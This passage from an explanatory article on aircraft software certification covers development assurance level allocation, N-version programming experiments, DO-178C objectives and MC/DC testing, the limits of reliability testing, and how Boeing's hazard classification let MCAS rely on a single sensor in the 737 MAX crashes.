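Member 1 must be at level A, because it can cause a failure condition alone. This also gives the set {1, 2} a member at the full level, so member 2 can be as low as C. The set {2, 3} needs either one member at A and the other at C, or both at B. Each of these choices also satisfies the main requirement for {2, 3, 4}, so member 4 can be at C. This leaves three allocations worth comparing:

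| Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (50) | C (20) | A (50) | C (20) | 140 |
| A (50) | A (50) | C (20) | C (20) | 140 |
| A (50) | B (40) | B (40) | C (20) | 150 |

The two allocations at 140 are the cheapest. The last allocation, which uses two level B members, costs 10 more because B + B = 80, while A + C = 70. If level B cost 30 instead of 40, that allocation would cost 130 and be the cheapest. The cheapest choice therefore depends on how much cheaper level B is than level A, which manufacturers may not know precisely at the start of a project.

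### Dividing the level of the wheel brakes

For the S18, the loss of all wheel braking is hazardous, which corresponds to level B. As a simplification, suppose this loss requires errors in both the green circuit, which the brake computer controls, and the blue circuit, which the pedals operate mechanically. If engineers have fully tested the mechanical parts of the blue circuit, they can treat them as equivalent to level A. The blue circuit would then exceed the required level B, so the computer could be as low as level D.

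However, the blue circuit doesn't help if the computer applies all the brakes after V1, which is catastrophic. If one program could do this, it would be the only member of its functional failure set and would have to be level A. A backup can lower the level needed to guard against losing a function, but it may not prevent the function from operating when it shouldn't.

The designers could instead divide the computer into two channels, one to command the brakes and the other to check the commands and cut off the pressure if they were wrong. Both channels would have to malfunction for the brakes to come on after V1. If the channels had independent designs but the same requirements, one program could be at level A and the other at level C, or both could be at level B. The function and the work of integrating the channels would stay at level A.

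Sorokos and colleagues used a computer program to search for the cheapest allocation for a whole wheel-brake system. They adapted the older example in ARP4761, which has a green and a blue pump, a selector valve, a brake computer and two valves that meter the pressure. The program derives a fault tree from a model of the system and extracts the minimal cut sets. It first assigns levels where only one is possible, such as when an item is the only member of a cut set. It then starts from a random permitted allocation, tries changes to it, and moves to the cheapest alternative it has not tried recently.

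The model had 531,441 (3¹²) possible allocations, the number that 12 separate choices with three options each would give. Many runs of the search all ended at the same total cost, and a check of every allocation confirmed that none had a lower cost. Larger systems may have too many allocations to check this way.

The researchers assumed level A for the system's output as an illustration. They acknowledged that the real level might be lower, but argued that this would only reduce the number of allocations to search. A lower level could also change which allocation is cheapest. In this study they kept the same costs, except that they raised the cost of level D to 10. For a two-member set at level A, the cheapest choice is A and C, at 70, against 80 for two Bs. For a two-member set at level B, it is two Cs, at 40, against 50 for B and D. A team that overestimated the severity of losing the brakes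 might therefore choose a different kind of design and spend more than it needed to.

Bieber, Delmas and Seguin had earlier translated the ARP4754A rules into a formal theory and built a tool from it (*DALculus*, 2011). Safety specialists can use the tool to check an allocation made by hand or to find the best one. According to Sorokos, the method turns the cut sets into equations with yes-or-no variables and solves them in milliseconds, even for industrial systems.

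The formal theory's main addition is working out independence along with the levels. The tool can identify which items need to be independent of each other, so designers can account for this before settling the design. Lanzani and colleagues still use it this way. In one of their examples, the failures of three satellite navigation receivers occur in the same set. The tool finds that two shared resources are enough if one serves the first receiver and the other serves the remaining two, because losing one resource would then not disable all three receivers.

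Formalizing the rules also exposed a disagreement about what they mean. Bieber and colleagues read the standard as requiring at least three mutually independent items in any cut set for a catastrophic condition. Sorokos could not find this requirement in the standard. The three-item reading is stricter than Beland's draft, which accepts a cut set with a single member if that member is at level A.

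### Are two level B developments as good as one at level A?

The case for accepting two level B members is that a catastrophe would require two teams to each make a mistake and fail to find it, and both mistakes to take effect in the same situation. If two programs each gave a wrong output in one of every 10,000 situations, independently of each other, both would be wrong in only one of every 100 million.

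This calculation assumes that programmers do not tend to make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a system runs all of them and uses the majority output.

The researchers asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests, which were different for each version so that they would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers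 then ran one million further tests on the 27 programs. They compared 241 results per test with those of another program, in which they had considerable confidence because it had been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In some tests, eight programs failed on the same input.

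Knight and Leveson later gave average failure rates in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A single version failed on 0.0007 of the inputs. If failures had been independent, at least two of three versions would have failed together on 3 × 0.0007² of the inputs, or about 1.5 per million. The measured rate was 40 per million. Using three versions instead of one reduced failures by a factor of about 17, but the factor would have been nearly 500 if the versions had failed independently.

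Some versions failed on the same inputs even though their faults were different and in unrelated parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson had suspected beforehand that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, and some of his former students supported N-version programming and objected to the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had followed a "casual programming process" and that a more disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the critics had not tested for independence in their own experiments. They also pointed to a NASA-led study with 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to the one the critics recommended and again found that failures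 were not independent.

The NASA figures are more encouraging for redundancy. The average failure rate was 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, compared with about 0.0001 if failures had been independent. Three versions were thus about twice as likely to fail as independence would predict, rather than 27 times. The amount of protection evidently varies between projects. The study's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that it depends on how far design faults lead to independent failures.

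Neither experiment compares two level B developments with one at level A. The students in the 1986 experiment worked for about 48 hours each on average and did not follow an aviation standard. Their programs failed much more often than would be tolerable in a critical aircraft system. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could establish independence at the reliability such systems need. If they are right, manufacturers and authorities have to rely on judgment when they treat two Bs as equivalent to an A. The experiments suggest that this judgment should not be based on multiplying two small probabilities.

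#### Mistakes in the shared specification

The 1986 experiment probably understates the problem in one respect. All 27 students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had carefully corrected after difficulties in an earlier study. If a mistaken requirement had remained and the comparison program had also followed it, the tests would have counted the resulting behavior as correct.

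Writing several specifications does not necessarily solve this. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment by Avizienis and his colleague John Kelly in which programmers worked from three specifications in different languages. One person had written all three, so a misunderstanding of the problem could have ended up in each. Another research group's more promising approach was to write two specifications independently and compare them mathematically before anyone started programming.

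According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming, but people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models can write many versions cheaply. Having more versions still will not help if they all follow the same faulty specification.

Using two programs to detect a mistake is easier than using them to keep a system working despite the mistake. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two different programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay, and the crew could continue safely using backup procedures. This arrangement works when losing the function is much less dangerous than letting it operate wrongly. It still fails if both programs make the same mistake,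 because their outputs then match.

#### How the drafters answered the regulators

Certification authorities raised similar concerns about the draft rules. Beland replied that two level B developments "don't easily make" a level A function, and that the committees did not intend to endorse N-version programming. He pointed out that the function and the integration would remain at level A. He answered the worry that manufacturers might end up with four level C items by saying that the text did not allow it.

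These safeguards limit how much depends on independence, but unevenly. If one member is at level A and the other at level C, engineers have examined one of them with full rigor and may have caught a weakness that both share. If both are at level B, neither has had level A scrutiny, so more depends on the claim that the designs are independent. The minimum levels prevent manufacturers from adding a poorly developed backup just to obtain a lower level for the main system. They do not define how different two designs must be before an authority should accept two Bs, so the manufacturer has to argue this in each case.

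## What does a level require of a developer, and does the added rigor make systems safer?

DO-178C lists the objectives that software developers must meet at each level, such as checking that the source code complies with the design. Developers can choose their own methods, but they must give the certification authority evidence that they have met each objective.

### What changes from level to level

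| Level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | 69 | 18 | Decision coverage |
| C | 62 | 5 | Statement coverage |
| D | 26 | 2 | No coverage requirement |
| E | 0 | 0 | No coverage requirement |

In an independent check, someone other than the person who did the work verifies it. This is different from independence between two designs.

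The largest step is from level D to level C. At level D, developers write high-level requirements, which describe what the program must do, and test the finished program against them. At level C, they must also write and verify the program's architecture and its low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly.

Level A adds only two objectives to level B: the stricter kind of test coverage, and a check of any machine code added by the compiler that does not correspond to the source code. But the number of objectives that need an independent check rises from 18 to 30.

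Developers also keep records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. They write plans, control every change and submit to audits. This work takes many people. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) describes a company that develops level A software for flight control computers. Its teams typically have five to ten programmers and 22 to 40 other specialists, not counting managers. These specialists write requirements, build simulators, test, audit, manage versions and deal with the authorities.

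### Three kinds of test coverage

Coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have exercised. Suppose a program extends an airplane's ground spoilers after landing, using this rule:

*If the spoilers are armed, and (there is weight on the wheels or the wheels are spinning), extend the spoilers.*

The rule has the form "A and (B or C)". The whole expression is a decision, and A, B and C are its conditions.

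**Statement coverage** (level C) requires the tests to execute every statement at least once. One test in which all three conditions are true is enough here, because it makes the program reach the instruction to extend the spoilers. If the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or", the program would still pass this test.

**Decision coverage** (level B) also requires each decision to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. The tester could add a second test in which the spoilers are not armed, but the program with the wrong "and" would pass that test too.

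**Modified condition/decision coverage** (level A), or MC/DC, also requires the tests to demonstrate that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests can do this:

| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Spoilers should extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the spoilers are armed, and their outcomes differ. Tests 1 and 3 likewise isolate the effect of weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the effect of spinning wheels. Test 1 also exposes the wrong "and", because a program with that error would not extend the spoilers without both the weight and wheel-spin signals.

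MC/DC requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Using fewer tests can let errors through. If the program extended the spoilers only when exactly one of the two signals was present, it would pass all four tests but fail on an ordinary landing, when the wheels are both spinning and bearing weight. A tester would probably still try an ordinary landing, because testers must derive their tests from the requirements and use coverage only to find what those tests missed.

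*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) attributes two other benefits to this combination. Tests based on the requirements can reach every branch of the code only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. The tests will also reveal code that no requirement calls for, which might do something unexpected in flight. A developer who replaced MC/DC with another form of thorough testing could lose both benefits without noticing, because the standard does not explain the purpose of most objectives.

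### Electronic hardware

DO-254 sets similar graded requirements for the design of custom electronics, with more verification and stricter record keeping at higher levels. At levels A and B, designers must do additional analysis, such as tracing the circuit paths through which a fault could disturb a critical function.

Companies have disagreed about how complete DO-254 is. In comments to EASA, the engine maker GE Aviation wanted to keep a statement that no agreed development assurance standard existed for airborne electronics. Embraer and Boeing replied in effect that the industry had been using DO-254 for years. EASA accepted that DO-254 gave some guidance for custom electronics but thought it might be insufficient for other kinds (*Comment-Response Document 2016-07*, 2017).

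### Why a level is not a failure rate

A developer who has met all 71 objectives has a lot of evidence that the program does what its requirements specify, but no estimate of how often it will fail. DO-178C offers no method for predicting software reliability from measurements taken during development. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the passage explaining that the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed".

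The alternative is to run the software and count failures. The earlier figure of about three billion failure-free hours comes from a simple formula. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a run so long that a program with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through it:

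e^(−10⁻⁹ × T) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours.

If the program failed once during the run, the tester would need about 4.7 billion hours to reach the same confidence. If the developers fixed the fault, the tester would, strictly speaking, have to start the test again.

Running many copies of the software at once shortens testing, but not enough to make it practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running simultaneously, a test that ended at the third failure would take an expected 342 years.

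Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester with no prior opinion should believe after *t*₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the probability that the program will last another *t* hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a million of lasting another billion hours. A tester could be more confident only by starting with a strong belief that the program was reliable, and would have to justify that belief with something other than the test.

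#### Finding and fixing faults

When a program fails, developers correct the fault, and statisticians can estimate from the intervals between failures how reliable the program has become. But the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so each later correction improves the program less. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyzed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

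Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend for six experimental programs. For the first, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five, finding the last fault would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Computers have become much faster since then, so developers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this but pointed out that it shifts the doubt to other parts of the argument. After a billion simulated hours, the main uncertainty may be whether the simulator resembles real flight, or whether the program that checks the results would detect a wrong one.

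Less demanding targets are more practical. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who only follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Is a level a safety objective?

People who know the procedure well still disagree about how levels relate to probabilities. EASA's guidance on safety objectives had a table that paired each severity class with a permitted probability. In 2016 EASA proposed adding the levels to that table, and sixteen organizations and individuals sent 58 comments.

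Airbus objected that assigning a level "is not a Safety Objective" and called the idea "brand new". In its view, the objective is an airplane in which catastrophic conditions are extremely improbable, and levels are part of a method for achieving it. EASA replied that for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the development process, such as level A, which manufacturers must meet.

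Some of the objections were more practical. Thales, which makes aircraft electronics, noted that a level belongs to a function or an item, and that engineers set it after considering every relevant failure condition. It warned that if the table paired catastrophic conditions only with level A, readers might think EASA no longer accepted two independent members at level B. Textron Aviation argued that EASA should amend the regulation before changing the guidance, because the regulation did not mention development errors.

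A commenter from the University of York strongly supported the proposal, saying that many organizations did not realize they faced two separate requirements. The commenter had several times seen organizations do the work for a level and then look for a probability they could claim in return, and called this "theoretically and practically incorrect". EASA's draft included a note that levels and probabilities have no direct correlation. Boeing said the note was true but confusing, because the table matched both to severity.

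EASA withdrew the change to the table, judging it too controversial for a routine update. It instead adopted wording based on suggestions from Airbus and Thales. Under this wording, the level should be commensurate with the severity of the failure conditions that the function or item contributes to, with credit for the system's architecture.

The York commenter was right that the two requirements need to be explicit. But EASA wrote in its reply that a probability "is translated into" a level, which makes the misreading easy.

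### How more checking could reduce accidents

The permitted failure rate falls as the severity of a failure rises, but the objectives at every level concern whether the software is correct. Developers just do more checking at higher levels. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure.

One answer is that the checking supports a different claim, that the program has no faults of the relevant kind. Littlewood and Strigini describe good development practice as evidence for the probability of this, the "probability of perfection". A program without such faults will not fail because of them, however long it runs.

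The two claims can be compared over the life of the fleet in the earlier example, which flies 60 million hours in total. If a failure condition occurs at a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance that it never occurs in that time is e^(−0.06), or about 94 percent. An assessor who is justifiably 94 percent sure that the software has no fault capable of causing the condition can therefore claim the same chance, without knowing how often the software would fail if it did have such a fault.

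A confidence of 94 percent sounds far more attainable than a rate of one in a billion. If each level's extra checking makes perfection more likely, the grading makes sense. But nobody has established what probability of perfection level A provides, or how much lower it is at level B. Rushby (2017) notes that if lower levels require less evidence, something must be lost, and that engineers need some measure of how much. He cites a NASA review of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument. The reviewers got implausible results from all 12 by slightly changing the proposals' own examples.

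A development method's past successes don't prove that its next system will succeed either. If a method has produced *n* successful systems out of *n*, and the assessor had no opinion of it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next system will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92 percent. Even that figure holds only if the new project resembles the old ones and all ten systems met their targets, which may take decades of flying to confirm.

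### The service record

The most encouraging evidence comes from airliners in service. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, wrote that more than 22,000 certified jets were flying and that no one had attributed the loss of an airplane in passenger service to a software failure. He found this "comforting and surprising". Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby credits improved ground-proximity warnings, which depend on software, with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a working airplane into the ground. Such crashes had caused half of all aviation deaths.

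If each of the 22,000 jets flew roughly 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would accumulate 66 million hours annually. One year without a loss caused by software would then show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of such losses was below about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is within the 10⁻⁷ per hour that regulators originally allowed for all catastrophic system failures together. The record of the whole fleet can therefore provide evidence that no manufacturer could obtain for a single program before certification.

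But an average over the whole fleet can hide a dangerous type of airplane. Daniels and Rushby wrote before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. The software that pushed the nose down in those crashes largely followed its requirements, so whether the crashes count as software failures depends on the definition. If they do, the rate for the whole fleet is still low, but the rate for the MAX, which had been in service for less than two years, was far above the target.

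The safety record also reflects pilots' ability to handle failures. In 2005, a failure in the unit that supplies speed and motion data upset a Boeing 777 in flight near Perth, Australia. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. Daniels worries that airliners have relied less on automation than people suppose, and that crews are becoming less able to cope when it fails. If so, software of the same quality could lead to more accidents.

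The record also cannot show which part of the system is responsible for it. Rushby thinks the software standard is probably sound, but he lists several other possible reasons for its apparent success. Investigators study every accident, and designers apply the lessons to later designs. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly. A small number of experienced companies build their systems, and Boeing and Airbus work closely with them. Every airliner has benefited from these conditions as well as from DO-178C or its predecessors, so there is no comparison group.

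### Defects at different levels

A more direct test would compare the faults in software developed to different levels, but very little such data is public. Daniels found no published defect rate for level A, no comparison of all the levels, and no measurement of any single objective's effect.

He does quote one relevant result, from Andy German's 2003 report on static analysis of the software for the Lockheed C-130J transport airplane. In static analysis, a tool examines code without running it. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B software. The programming language seemed to matter more. C had consistently high anomaly rates, while SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, had the best results, at one anomaly per 250 lines.

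This result is weak evidence against grading as a whole. Levels A and B share 69 objectives under the current standard, and they shared almost all of their objectives under the older one. Static analysis also misses some kinds of fault, and an anomaly in the code may not affect safety. Comparing A with D would be more informative. Still, the result counts against the assumption that the extra cost of level A over level B produces visibly cleaner code.

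Software can also vary a lot in quality while meeting the same objectives. Umer compared two similar projects at the flight-control company, one that followed the traditional sequence of development phases and one that worked in short cycles. The short-cycle project had less than half the defect density of the other and still met the level A objectives. These results suggest that quality depends a lot on how a team does the work, though two projects at one company can't establish which approach is better.

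### Mistakes that the objectives do not catch

Daniels consulted Peter Ladkin's catalog of computer-related airliner incidents and concluded that in most of them the software had correctly implemented requirements that were unsafe in some unforeseen circumstance. More checking of the code would not fix this problem.

His example is the Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in 1993. The airplane landed on a wet runway in a shifting wind, and one main wheel touched down well before the other. Its logic for recognizing a landing, which resembled the spoiler rule above, delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers. Even if a programmer implemented such a rule perfectly and satisfied MC/DC, the airplane would still be slow to stop.

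This pattern is partly a success for DO-178C and its predecessors, which aim to make software match its requirements. Daniels says very few incidents seem to have come from software that didn't. But the pattern also means that level A software is only as safe as the requirements its developers receive.

Holloway and Graydon (2018) reached the same conclusion from the text of the standard in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA. They reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C, starting with level D and adding what each higher level contributes. The level D argument is roughly that the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, that the finished program satisfies them, and that the developers' planning, verification and record keeping justify confidence in both claims. Level C adds the architecture and low-level requirements between the high-level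 requirements and the program. Levels B and A mainly strengthen the case for trusting the checks.

They observed that the argument relies fundamentally on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. If either is wrong, meeting all 71 objectives will not make the airplane safe. They also found it "difficult to discern" the standard's warrants, which are the reasons a given piece of evidence supports a given conclusion.

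### Critics and defenders

Littlewood and Strigini are among the strongest critics. They accept that stricter practices for more critical software are reasonable in principle, but say there is little hard evidence that these practices work. They call the industry's failure to document decades of experience a missed opportunity. They extend their complaint to IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics that also uses graded levels. Its users had not agreed on what can be concluded about a system's reliability when its developers have followed the recommended practices.

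Some defenders of DO-178B use the critics' point that nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ by testing to argue that the standard was right not to ask for it. This is a fair defense against a demand for impossible tests, but it does not show that the objectives are the right substitute. Littlewood and Strigini respond that when the evidence is limited, assessors should openly say how confident they are.

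Another option is to have manufacturers argue directly that each system is safe. Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *DesCert*, note that the activities in many standards affect safety only indirectly. They describe an alternative called Overarching Properties, under which developers must show that they have captured the system's intended behavior accurately, that the design conforms to it, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. Under the first requirement, the assessor would at least face the question that mattered at Warsaw.

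Rushby sees the attraction of such arguments but also a risk. A standard draws on the experience of many people and sets minimum requirements, while a custom argument may be only as good as the people who write and review it. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case, a document that presents such an argument, was worthless.

The lack of data matters most when companies want to save money by dropping objectives. Daniels warns that if nobody knows why the standard works, the industry could stop doing something essential and find out through an accident. He proposed an experiment with existing open-source software, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. One team would verify it to level D. A second would verify it to level C, then do the additional work for B and A, recording the effort and defects found at each stage. The experiment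 would measure only how well the checks find faults in finished code, not whether stricter development prevents them, but it could show where the defects found no longer justify the extra effort.

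## What happens when the hazard assessment is wrong?

Every later step in the procedure depends on the severity class. If engineers rate a failure condition as less severe than it is, they will allow it to happen too often, require too little of the design and assign too low a development assurance level. They can then do all the remaining work correctly and still produce a dangerous airplane. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed their noses down.

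### What MCAS did

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an airliner that dates from 1967. Its engines are larger than those of the previous version, the 737 NG, and sit higher and farther forward. In tight turns and near a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow, as the FAA (2020) explains in its review of the airplane's return to service. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computers' software.

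MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder on the column. It activated when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) rose above a threshold. It moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds.

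The airplane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still read high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again by the same amount, regardless of its position. Suppose a faulty sensor always read high, and the pilots reversed 1.5 of every 2.5 degrees. After five cycles, the stabilizer would be 5 degrees out of position. The FAA found that after repeated movements, pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column alone.

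### Why Boeing classed the hazard as major

Boeing considered that MCAS might operate when it shouldn't. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing identified two hazards of "uncommanded MCAS" in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and maneuvers of ordinary flight. One was a movement to the limit of MCAS's authority. Boeing classed both as major, the class that includes a significant increase in the pilots' workload.

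The class depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions:

- Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can override it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Overriding it does not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the column, for example by re-trimming.
- They follow the emergency procedures they have memorized.

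Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, not just for MCAS, and they were consistent with FAA regulations and the agency's guide to flight testing. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing expected pilots to treat it as a runaway stabilizer, which they already had a procedure for. They would flip two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor, then turn a wheel by hand.

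Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer only 1.08 degrees in that time. The four-second assumption comes from guidance for test pilots, which allows one second to recognize a failure and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) criticized this use of the guidance. The reviewers, who came from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, found no studies that supported the guidance. They cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

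A short calculation illustrates how much the class demanded of the pilots. A major condition may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. If it causes a crash whenever the crew responds wrongly, then to keep such crashes to one in a billion hours, crews can fail no more than once in 10,000 times:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Boeing did not have to defend such a figure, because FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a correct response under certain conditions.

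### What the simulator trials left out

Boeing checked its assumptions by having pilots fly the failure in an engineering simulator. The engineers moved the simulated stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the column get heavier.

But the engineers did not simulate a fault that would make MCAS do this, such as a false reading from an angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing explained to the NTSB that it was studying how pilots would respond to uncommanded MCAS operation, whatever the cause, which is natural in a top-down assessment. But the cause affected what the pilots would experience. A false high reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides of the cockpit disagree.

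Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker came on during takeoff. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds. The crew corrected the movement and extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

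On March 10, 2019, the left sensor of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 suddenly read 59 degrees higher than the right one. This crew apparently used the cutout switches, but the stabilizer was still out of position and they had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before impact, the flight recorder showed electric trim working again, which suggests that someone had moved the switches back. Five seconds after the pilots' last brief trim inputs, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

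A different crew had flown the Lion Air airplane on its previous flight, with the same sensor fault, and landed safely. After several nose-down movements, they used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. The captain then switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, and investigators looked at these three because of the crashes. Still, two losses in three flights are hard to reconcile with a failure rate of one in 10,000. The NTSB noted that the crews responded differently on all three flights and that none of the responses matched Boeing's assumptions.

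### A more powerful function in the same class

Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. The stabilizer is very effective at high speed, so small movements were enough. During flight tests, Boeing found that the airplane also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect. Boeing therefore extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees.

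After deciding on the change in March 2016, Boeing had pilots evaluate MCAS again in a motion simulator and concluded that the hazard class should stay the same. However, the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any version of the MCAS software after the one that covered only high speeds. Boeing went through two more revisions before certification. It did not update the written safety assessment because it considered high speed the critical case.

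This has some logic, because each degree of stabilizer movement has more effect at high speed. But the low-speed version could move the stabilizer farther, and soon after takeoff, when the airplane has little height to recover. Boeing also reasoned that several false activations would be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would return the stabilizer to its proper position after the first activation and every later one.

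Around the same time, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual. The FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the function. The documents sent to the FAA's certification staff did not describe the extension to low speeds, so the people who might have questioned the hazard classification had little reason to.

### How a single sensor could pass

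The severity class affects more than how carefully programmers work. It also determines which designs are acceptable:

| | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted frequency per flight hour | About 10⁻⁵ | About 10⁻⁹ |
| May a single failure cause it? | Yes, if the failure is rare enough | No |
| Starting development level | C | A |
| Could MCAS rely on one sensor? | Yes | No |

Because the hazard was classified as major, Boeing had to show only that a false activation would be rare. The reviewers found that MCAS did not compare readings between sensors and had no effective limit on its total authority. In the earlier example of a fleet that flies 60 million hours, the limit for a major condition permits about 600 occurrences. If one crew in a hundred responded wrongly, about six of those occurrences would end in a crash.

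Boeing classed one MCAS failure as hazardous, apparently for flight outside the normal envelope. But it also assumed a probability of only 10⁻³ that the airplane would be outside that envelope. The system could therefore fail at a rate of up to 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the limit for a major condition, and still meet the hazardous limit of 10⁻⁷. The reviewers objected that this was not a standard way to satisfy section 25.1309. In their view, the 10⁻³ figure was meant to help engineers choose flight tests.

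Boeing also had an analysis of how sensor failures would affect the whole airplane, but it covered only the worst combination, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But the failure of a single sensor mattered more. Two sensors rarely fail on the same flight, so the risk of a catastrophe that requires both to fail may be acceptable. A single failure is much more common, and with MCAS on board it was enough to endanger the airplane.

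The rules for modified airplanes contributed to this oversight. When a manufacturer amends an existing type certificate, the FAA looks at the parts that change and the parts that those changes affect. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG, and MCAS did not affect them. The process did not cover the effects of unchanged parts on new ones, such as the sensors' effect on MCAS.

### Would a higher software level have helped?

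The two hazard classes Boeing used would correspond to levels C and B. The NTSB and the Joint Authorities Technical Review do not report which level the MCAS software had. The FAA's description of the replacement software names DO-178B as the standard but does not give a level either. The original MCAS software may have been at a higher level than MCAS alone required, because the same computers also perform automatic landings.

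A higher level for the software would probably not have prevented the crashes. MCAS was supposed to move the stabilizer when the sensor reading passed a threshold, and it did. If a tester at level A had supplied a high reading, the software would have issued the specified stabilizer command and passed the test. The tester could also have met the requirement for modified condition/decision coverage without asking whether the reading was accurate.

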